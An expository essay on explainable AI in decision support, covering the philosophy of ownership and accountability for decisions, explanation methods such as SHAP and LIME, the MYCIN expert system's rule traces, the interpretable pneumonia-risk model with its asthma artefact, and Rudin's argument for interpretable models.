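# Explainability of AI Decision Support and Users' Ownership of and Accountability for Decisions

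## Opacity, justification, ownership and accountability: what the terms mean

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Doctors use these systems to read scans, banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and employers to sort job applications. Many current systems run on machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data. Often neither users nor developers can follow how a model gets from input to output, yet the user still signs the decision and may have to defend it to a patient, an applicant or a court. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make these outputs understandable to users. Whether their methods help a user justify a decision is a separate question from whether the decision is still the user's own, so the two need separate terms.

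In *Owning Decisions*, the philosopher Zeiser (2024) describes Susan, a recruiter for a large company who has one job to offer and many applicants. If Susan read every application herself, she would judge candidates by what she values on the company's behalf. She aims for gender balance and diversity, but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. Because time is short, she uses a tool that ranks the applicants by useful skills and recommends the promising ones. She has a good general idea of how the tool works, but does not know how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how a declared commitment to diversity affects the ranking, and she cannot easily change either.

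### Decision support and opacity

Susan's tool recommends a candidate, but Susan decides whom to hire. If the company let the software send out the offer and the rejections, the decision would be automated. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines a decision as an allocation of resources that actually changes the state of things, and a recommendation as a suggestion that someone make such a decision. By this definition, most so-called decision tools do not make decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation draws a similar line by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The line is less clear in practice. If Susan has one afternoon to review hundreds of files and offers the job to the candidate the tool ranks first, her part in the decision is a formality.

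Opacity is the condition in which a person cannot tell why a system gave its output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three sources of it. The first is secrecy, where companies and public bodies keep a system's workings to themselves, for instance to protect a trade secret. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code or a statistical model. The third is complexity at scale. A model may combine so many variables in so many ways that even an expert with full access cannot follow it in human terms. A user may well face all three at once.

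Explanation methods mainly reduce the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. They give a simplified account of how the model behaves, and if the account is in plain words, readers also need less training to understand it. They mostly can't overcome secrecy. Some methods need only the ability to feed a model inputs and record its outputs, so an outsider could in principle apply them to a tool whose code is secret, but the vendor controls that access. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, leave proprietary secrecy to regulators and write only about models that are hard to follow in principle.

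Openness does not remove complexity either. A review for the European Parliament, which Tajouri and colleagues summarise, uses "transparency" to mean access to a system's internal workings, such as its code, documentation and training data. It uses "explainability" to mean meaningful information that goes beyond these. If the vendor gave Susan all the code, she would still not know why one candidate ranks above another.

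### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how an output arose, while a justification gives reasons that show a decision was right or reasonable. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition in which an explanation answers how the system arrived at its prediction, and a justification answers why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. Lawyers tend to ask for more than correctness. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes a legal usage in which a justification sets out why a decision is right and just, and an explanation is one part of it.

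Susan can have an explanation without a justification. Suppose a readout accurately shows that the tool ranked one man first mainly because his employment history has no gaps. Susan now knows how the ranking arose. But if she thinks gaps are a poor reason to reject people, since many come from caring for children, she cannot defend the hire with the reasons that produced the ranking.

She can also have a justification without an explanation. Even without a readout, she can read the top candidate's file, find every skill that the job requires, and defend the offer on that basis. But this defence shows only that the candidate is good. She still depends on a ranking that she cannot explain for the claim that the people whose files she never opened were worse.

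In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it relieves pain, because trials support its use and regulators have approved it. To show that explanation is not sufficient, they imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but then cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Nobody who understood this rule would trust it, even though anyone could explain its results.

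Their argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is the consideration that moved someone to act, whether or not it was good. A normative reason is one that actually counts in favour of the act. Someone who eats spinach in the mistaken belief that it is rich in iron has a motivating reason but, as far as iron is concerned, no normative one. Babic and colleagues hold that an explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that current methods for explaining black-box models (models whose users cannot follow how they get from input to output) fail to do so. They also hold that normative reasons are enough to justify using a model that is also reliable.

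Baum and colleagues reach nearly the opposite view using a case similar to Susan's. Herbert, a human resources manager, reviews ten applications and counts a candidate named April among the best three. The system, which a trustworthy body has accredited, leaves her out of its top three without explanation. It may have a bug or a bias against Black women, or it may have picked up a pattern that Herbert missed, such as people with April's qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is equally arbitrary whether he follows the recommendation or overrides it. When he and the system agree, the recommendation doesn't change his decision. An unexplained recommendation is therefore least useful when the two disagree, which is when it could have improved the decision. Baum and colleagues concede that a known track record, Herbert's or the system's, would ease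 the problem, but in hiring it is hard to establish who has been right.

These arguments apply to different choices. Test results can justify a company's decision to buy a ranking tool, much as trials justify a regulator's decision to license a painkiller. But they give Susan little help when the ranking contradicts her own reading of a file and she has to choose between them. They do not help the rejected candidate much either. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale, which transparency about the system does not provide.

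### Three questions about responsibility

Zeiser, drawing on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, divides responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. Attributability concerns whose decision it was. A decision is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's value-judgements, as when a lenient judge makes a lenient decision. Answerability concerns who can explain and justify the decision to others. Accountability concerns who should be blamed or praised for it, and usually presupposes that the person knew what they were doing and had control over it.

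The same person is often, but not always, the answer to all three questions. A manager may take the blame for an employee's decision. A recruiter who followed a black-box model may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for relying on the model carelessly. Not everyone accepts the division. The philosopher Angela Smith treats answerability as the only real kind of responsibility, and many scholars of public administration treat it as part of accountability. The division is still useful for decision support, because a tool can undermine one part without affecting the others. Much of the older debate about responsibility and AI concerned weapons and self-driving cars that act on their own, where the pressing question was whom to blame. In Susan's case there is an obvious person to blame, but it is less clear that the choice was hers.

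### The attributability gap

Zeiser calls this problem the attributability gap. It arises when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and the person using it has not endorsed those values as their own. If Susan follows the ranking without grasping which qualities were decisive, somebody's view of a good employee, which she never adopted, has shaped the hire. The decision is then less hers than it would have been, and how much less depends on how far she understands the tool and how close its values are to her own. Even if the tool's values happen to match Susan's exactly, Zeiser does not count the result as an expression of her judgement unless she had some insight into those values.

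This problem differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Automation bias produces overreliance, which means following advice when it is wrong. If Susan verified every fact in every file, she would follow the tool's wrong advice less often, but the checking would not show her what counts as merit in the tool's recommendations. Baum and colleagues separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about what the facts count for. Zeiser considers the second kind the more serious threat to attributability, because a tool can have every fact right and still reflect a different outlook from its user's.

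Zeiser considers three remedies. The first is for Susan to endorse the tool's values, which she can do only if she can see them. Explanation methods can show which information drove an output, but the user still has to work out what reason, if any, lies behind it. Zeiser therefore prefers, where possible, models that users can understand from the outset. If Susan sees the values and disagrees with them, the second remedy is to let her customise the tool. Asking her to state or select her preferences works better than predicting them from her past behaviour, since a prediction gives her nothing to endorse. A neural network that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what other physicians would have chosen has the same weakness. It passes on those physicians' value-judgements in bulk, and the doctor who reads its scores cannot tell why they would have considered a treatment good.

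The remaining remedy is to keep values out of the tool by limiting it to description. A descriptive system reports that a mole is potentially cancerous, and the doctor decides whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. This returns the most visible value-judgements to the person, but others remain in the description. Developers choose what to measure, which data to collect, how to label them and which standard of fairness the output should meet. They also decide how strong the evidence must be before the system reports a finding, which depends on whether they think a missed cancer is worse than a needless operation. Suppose Susan replaces her ranking with a tool that only scores each applicant's work ethic. If the developers measured work ethic by long hours, the workaholics she is wary of will score well, and the score will look like a plain fact about them.

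One objection is that people adopt other people's judgements whenever they rely on a scientific study or a witness. Zeiser grants this but replies that designers often make choices about a machine-learning model by intuition, without a formal method that an outsider could inspect. That seems to be a difference of degree, since plenty of scientific work also relies on craft. Zeiser does not claim that every gap is harmful. If all that matters is that somebody is liable, a person can agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the system does, regardless of whose values the outcome expresses.

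### Accountability before a forum

Bovens (2007), writing about European government in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity. They don't have to occur, but if they aren't possible, the actor is only passing on information. Susan's forums might include her head of department and, if a rejected applicant sues, a labour court.

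On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability. If a company publishes its ranking formula on its website, nobody has held it to account unless some particular body examines the formula, questions the company and can act on the answers. Opacity interferes with the first step of this process, in which the actor explains and justifies their conduct. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls this step answerability. Susan can truthfully tell the court that she followed the recommendation, but when the judge asks why that was reasonable in this applicant's case, she may be unable to say. The court can still sanction her, so she remains accountable for a decision she cannot justify.

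### Felt ownership

Whether Susan feels that the decision is hers is a psychological question. Organisational psychologists, following a theory that Jon Pierce and colleagues set out in 2001, study psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" whoever legally owns it. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) lists its three possible sources: perceived control over the thing, intimate knowledge of it, and investment of oneself in it. Researchers measure this feeling by questionnaire. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) asked people who had used AI to prepare for a negotiation to rate three statements on seven-point scales: that the preparation felt like their own work, that they felt responsible for its content, and that it reflected their own reasoning. The last two resemble accountability and attributability, but the ratings record only participants' own perceptions.

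An opaque tool could weaken all three sources. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People disowned work they had merely approved ("I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge") and work they did not understand. One respondent felt no responsibility for code they could not follow. Needing the AI did not have the same effect. Only 42% were definitely sure they could have done the owned task without it, compared with 63% for the disowned task. The survey is small, with 52 complete responses, mostly from well-educated heavy users of AI recruited through the researchers' own networks. It also concerns everyday tasks in which nobody else's job or health was at stake.

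Feeling ownership may affect what people do next. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals that a language model had written for them, and that the strength of this feeling predicted whether they later acted. Feeling ownership is also separate from claiming authorship. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants felt little ownership of AI-written postcard messages but did not name the AI as the author.

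Felt ownership and attributability can occur separately because felt ownership depends on a sense of control, knowledge and effort, while attributability depends on whether the decision expresses the person's values. Susan might spend a week adjusting filters, comparing profiles and interviewing the finalists. The hire would then feel entirely hers, even if a weighting she never saw had removed every applicant with a career break. Or she might study the tool's criteria in January, agree with all of them, and in June approve its first choice in ten seconds. That decision expresses her values but may not feel like hers. A designer could therefore increase felt ownership without narrowing the attributability gap.

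### Kinds of explanation

Explanations of a model differ in where they come from and in how much they cover. An interpretable model is simple enough in form for people to read directly. Tajouri and colleagues give a lending example, in which the bank refuses a loan if this score exceeds a threshold:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

The formula itself serves as the explanation. A black-box model needs a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. Both kinds of explanation can be local, covering one case, or global, covering the whole model.

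| | One case (local) | Whole model (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Each factor's contribution to one applicant's score | The full formula or set of rules |
| Post hoc method | Feature scores for one output; a simple stand-in model; the changes in the input that would have altered the output | Feature scores averaged over many cases |

SHAP, a widely used post hoc method, produces feature scores. It splits an output f(x) into the model's average output φ₀ and a contribution φᵢ from each feature:

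f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

In Tajouri and colleagues' example, the average risk score is 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives a score of 0.8 and a refusal. SHAP calculates these contributions using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, which Babic and colleagues illustrate with a taxi. If Alice orders the car, it costs $10, and $10 more when Bob joins. If Bob orders it, it costs $15, and $5 more when Alice joins. Averaging the two cases gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50. SHAP treats the features as the passengers and the output as the fare.

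LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of one case, records the black-box model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. That formula is the explanation for the case. Babic and colleagues object that a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere, so another applicant would get a different formula, and neither formula would show what happens inside the model. They see the same fault in SHAP. Their objection is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Interpretable models have the advantage on this measure, but a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be hard to find, especially for text and images, and job applications consist largely of text.

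## MYCIN: a medical adviser whose every rule could be read

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. A Stanford University group began work on it in 1972, starting with blood infections and later adding meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they choose drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous candidates. MYCIN did the same using about 450 if-then rules, which its builders wrote with specialists in infectious disease. The computer scientist Allen Newell, in his *Foreword* to the team's collected papers, called it the granddaddy of expert systems, the programs that encode specialists' knowledge in this way. MYCIN was an interpretable model, and anyone could print out its rules and read them.

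### Rules and certainty factors

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give a typical rule. If the organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold a standard violet stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8, that it belongs to the genus Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor. It expresses how strongly the specialists would believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely held, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them like this:

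combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a)

One meningitis rule gave a certainty of 0.4 for the bacterium E. coli if the patient was taking steroids, and another gave 0.2 if the patient was an alcoholic. If both rules applied, the combined certainty was 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52.

These numbers look like probabilities, but William Clancey observed in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that in many rules they mixed the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing treatment. Clancey, a computer scientist, joined the project in 1975 and later tried to turn MYCIN into a tutor for medical students. A doctor who saw 0.52 for E. coli could not tell how much of the number reflected its likelihood and how much the danger of missing it. This is a small case of Zeiser's attributability gap, since a value judgement shaped the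 advice and the user could not see it, even though the number was visible.

### Asking why and how

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules with conclusions about identity, then tried to establish the conditions of those rules, which became goals in turn. When it could not work out a fact it needed, it prompted the doctor for it. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor could type WHY in response to any of them.

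In the example from Scott and colleagues, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is trying to apply. The program has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient caught it outside hospital, Rule 37 gives strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli, and weak evidence (0.1) for another bacterium. The doctor types WHY again to move up one level in the program's reasoning. The program needs the family to identify the organism, and it prints Rule 3, which connects the two.

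The command HOW worked in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to the rule or answer behind it. When the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 27, which assigned a certainty of 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the conclusion that the organism avoids oxygen. When the doctor asked how it had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

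MYCIN drew these answers from a record it kept as it ran, a tree of goals showing which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the feature grew out of a debugging command that showed programmers the current rule in computer code. At a weekly meeting, the team realised that an English version would partly justify each question to a doctor.

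A trace of this kind is faithful in a way that SHAP and LIME are not, because it showed the actual rules the program was executing. It also differs from the reasons that language models now write for their answers, which need not match the process that produced them. But the trace covered only one sense of "why". It showed which rule needed the fact and what that rule would help to conclude, but could not explain the order of the questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which the team had typed them in, so it asked about alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 came before Rule 543, not for any medical reason.

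### What doctors said they wanted

The team believed from early on that doctors would refuse advice they could not question, and that earlier programs based purely on statistics had failed for this reason. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* acknowledges that only a controlled study in a clinic could have shown whether explanations made a difference, and that the team relied on intuition until 1980.

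Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, then surveyed 146 physicians about what they would demand of a computer adviser. Edward Shortliffe had designed MYCIN for his doctorate. Of the physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. The physicians rated 15 possible demands from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

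| Demand on the system | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The doctors rated explanation first and perfect accuracy near the bottom. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that "dogmatically offers advice", however accurate it was. This was their interpretation, since the questionnaire had no item about dogmatic advice. Few of the doctors had used such a system, so the ratings show only what they thought they would want from one. The sample was also drawn heavily from one university and from people interested enough to attend a course, and only 41%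 of the second group returned their questionnaires.

On balance, the doctors surveyed expected patients to blame the computer for errors in their care, but the team put the responsibility on the doctor. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that because physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, they must understand the basis of the advice well enough to accept responsibility for acting on it. Whether MYCIN's traces gave them that understanding depended on what the rules contained.

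### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's simplest rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In 1975 Clancey wrote an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that he had known what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

The reason is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. The rule included neither the chemistry nor the damage to teeth, and MYCIN had no other rule from which to derive them. The team recorded an author, a date and sometimes a written justification for its rules, but *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that the program could only print these as text. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had not recommended tetracycline for a six-year-old, the complete and accurate answer was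 that the child was under eight. The doctor could repeat this explanation to the parents, but it did not justify the advice because it left out what was wrong with the drug.

The missing reason matters most when a doctor is considering an override. Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the best available treatment. A doctor who knows that the rule is there to protect teeth can decide that staining is the lesser harm and prescribe the drug, but one who knows only the rule cannot tell whether to break it. The rule combines a fact about chemistry with a judgement about how much discoloured teeth matter, and the doctor needs to see both to make the decision their own.

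Other rules could mislead even a careful reader. The alcoholism rule required the patient to be over 17 to stop the program from asking whether small children drank, but the age requirement looks like a medical criterion for that kind of meningitis. Clancey found that the people who wrote the rules had used conditions for several such purposes, and the format did not distinguish them.

He also found that specialists often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively. They had stopped thinking about the intermediate steps because these rarely changed from one patient to the next. It would therefore be unfair to fault only MYCIN for the missing reasons. Unlike MYCIN, though, a specialist can look up the reason or work it out when a case is unusual.

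### Adding the missing reasons

Clancey first had to decide how much explanation to add. The chemistry of tetracycline can be explained down to the bonds between molecules, but most people are satisfied with far less detail. He concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already understand, such as the idea that a drug should not cause unwanted changes to the body. The risk is that an explanation can be satisfying and useful without being true. For example, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research had discredited this account, but it remained a good way to remember the rule.

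Clancey wrote a program that related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs, and are less able to fight infection. The reader still had to know the remaining steps, such as how the bacteria get from the lungs to the brain.

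Clancey then rebuilt the rule base as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which separated medical facts from the strategy for using them. For instance, a general instruction to consider unusual causes after common ones was written separately and applied to any disease. The program could now give a reason for the order of its questions. The team needed many hours with the rules' original authors to work out what they had meant.

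William Swartout at MIT took a different approach with XPLAIN, described in 1983. XPLAIN generated an advice program from a model of medical causes and a set of general treatment principles, and kept a record of how it had derived each part. Swartout used it to build an adviser on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The adviser lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium, and the record contained the reason: calcium and digitalis both make heart muscle more likely to fire on its own, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.

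In Swartout's system, the medical reasons had helped to produce the program's behaviour. Clancey wrote his justification of MYCIN's alcoholism rule afterwards, and the program would have reached the same conclusion without it. He did not think MYCIN should have used such justifications in its reasoning, because experts who reasoned through every causal step would be slow, and many of the steps cannot be observed in a patient. By 1993 he had also stopped regarding a rule's justification as an objective fact to be stored with the rule. He argued that people can give many reasons for and against a rule as circumstances change, and that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on its users as well as its design.

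### Good advice that nobody used

A doctor might still justify following MYCIN by pointing to its record, much as Babic and colleagues point to trials to justify using paracetamol. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) provided some of that record. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. For each case the team collected ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford infectious disease faculty, one each from a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

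The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism. It beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows that it performed about as well as specialists on ten written case summaries, but does not show that doctors would have treated patients better with its help.

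The specialists also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them recommended penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. A doctor treating that patient would need to know the reasons for and against the second drug, and a 65% approval rate would be little help.

MYCIN never entered routine use. The team never carried out its planned ward trial, so no hospital rejected the program. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives ordinary reasons why it was not used. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers, many of which were already in the laboratory's computers, and a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money for extending the rules was hard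 to find, and the researchers wanted to work on something new. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its advice out of date. Later accounts often attribute MYCIN's lack of use to fear of lawsuits or doctors' distrust of computers, but the team discussed liability and professional pride mainly as reasons why a program must explain itself.

Their next system, ONCOCIN, supports this account. It advised on cancer drugs, took five to seven minutes to use, and replaced a form that doctors already filled in by hand. Stanford's cancer clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited basis in 1981.

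### The doctor as petitioner

Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, blamed the poor uptake of such programs partly on the role they gave to doctors. In the model they criticised, a doctor who cannot solve a case gives the facts to the program and waits for its answer. Both had helped to develop INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across general internal medicine, so they were writing about their own work as well as other people's. Their two-page editorial is based on experience and does not measure how much this role put doctors off.

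The description fits MYCIN despite its explanations. Doctors could use WHY and HOW to question any step of the program's reasoning, but they had little opportunity to use their own. They could not volunteer a fact that seemed crucial and had to wait for the program to ask about it. *Major Lessons from This Work* admits that this design left users "in the undesirable position of asking a machine for help".

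The Stanford group tried to change this with a version of ONCOCIN that criticised doctors' treatment plans. The doctor entered a plan, and the program interrupted only if it rated that plan significantly worse than its own, and then it had to explain the difference. The doctor had therefore made a judgement before any advice appeared. The explanations came in cases of disagreement, where Baum and colleagues think a recommendation without reasons is least useful.

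## The pneumonia model: replacing a neural network with one doctors can read

Specialists wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, but in the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested models that learned from patient records. They wanted to predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems.

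The most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums that nobody can follow in medical terms, but the project decided not to use them on patients. In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, explained this decision with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They also proposed a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable.

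### The asthma rule

Another method in the project learned if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

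The records showed how patients fared with the care they received, but the project required predicting how they would fare if they went home. A hospital that followed the rule would send home the kind of patients who had survived because hospitals treated them aggressively.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care, and the networks had learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model that gives each feature a single weight. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

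This choice reduced accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The neural networks scored 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and the gap on another dataset was about 0.02.

### A sum of curves

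Caruana and colleagues proposed a generalised additive model (GAM) with pairwise terms, or GA2M. It calculates a patient's risk like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. The base score β₀ is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features that matter jointly. Logistic regression is the special case where there are no pair terms and every fⱼ is a straight line.

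The computer builds the curves from small decision trees. It starts with flat curves, fits a tree on one feature to the errors the model still makes, and adds the tree's output to that feature's curve. It repeats this across the features for many rounds, then searches the remaining errors for useful pairs of features. The pneumonia data had 46 features, which make 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model kept ten. The researchers trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the variation between resamples to calculate error bars for each curve.

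Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elderly patient with asthma has raised blood urea, which can indicate kidney damage:

score = −2.0 (base) + 0.8 (age) + 0.6 (blood urea) − 0.3 (asthma) = −0.9

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.9) ≈ 0.29

The model estimates the risk of death at 29%, and the doctor can see how much each feature contributed. These contributions are faithful, unlike SHAP's feature scores, because the model calculates the risk from their sum.

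### Reading and editing the curves

Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients from the 1990s data and tested it on another 4,352. The curve for age is flat until 50, rises slowly until about 66 and then climbs steeply. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever compiled the records had entered every normal rate as zero.

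The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which had gone unnoticed in the 1990s project. The researchers suspected the same cause, since these patients may also receive earlier and more aggressive care.

A clinician can correct such a term by setting it to zero. The invented patient's score then rises to −0.6 and the risk to about 35%. This does not affect the rest of the model, because each curve averages zero across the training patients. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, because the curves for related features, such as wheezing, could pick up part of the same pattern.

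Setting the term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, though, when it raises the risk for a patient who goes home. The clinician can instead redraw the term so that asthma adds points. Adding 0.3 would give a risk of about 43%. But the records contain few asthma patients who went without aggressive treatment, so they provide little evidence about whether 0.3 is right. The edit would probably also make the model look worse in tests, since the asthma patients in the test data received aggressive treatment too.

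Doctors reading the curves can catch only the errors that look wrong. Asthma stood out because treatment had reversed its apparent effect. If intensive care also saved many patients with very high fevers, the fever curve would still rise, but it would understate the risk for someone at home. The curve would look plausible, so a doctor would have no reason to change it. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations and should not be read as causal. They could not tell, for example, whether a small jump in risk at 67 came from retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

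Size also limits how thoroughly doctors can check such a model. The researchers built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each patient, they sorted the terms by how much they raised that person's risk. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had already been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. A doctor could check these reasons against the patient's notes, but nobody could carefully inspect thousands of curves for another asthma rule. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that a model described as interpretable can have too many features, or features too heavily engineered, for people to read it directly.

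The 2015 results suggested that readability had cost almost nothing:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees added in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

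The table does not include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. Caruana and colleagues did not report results for the other pneumonia dataset, where the networks had led by 0.09. They also did not report a trial in which doctors used the model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

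Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than black-box models explained afterwards. An explanation that matched a black-box model in every case could replace the model, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a user cannot tell whether it is wrong in the case at hand.

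Interpretable models also help users add what they know. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects many do not know it is missing. They would see the omission if they could read the model. The doctor in the pneumonia case benefits in the same way from seeing that someone has set the asthma term to zero.

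Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, performance on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1% between algorithms. The team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data errors this revealed.

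Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that a computer learned from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if published. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether three rules can match the best machine-learning model, although Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods do no better at predicting reoffending.

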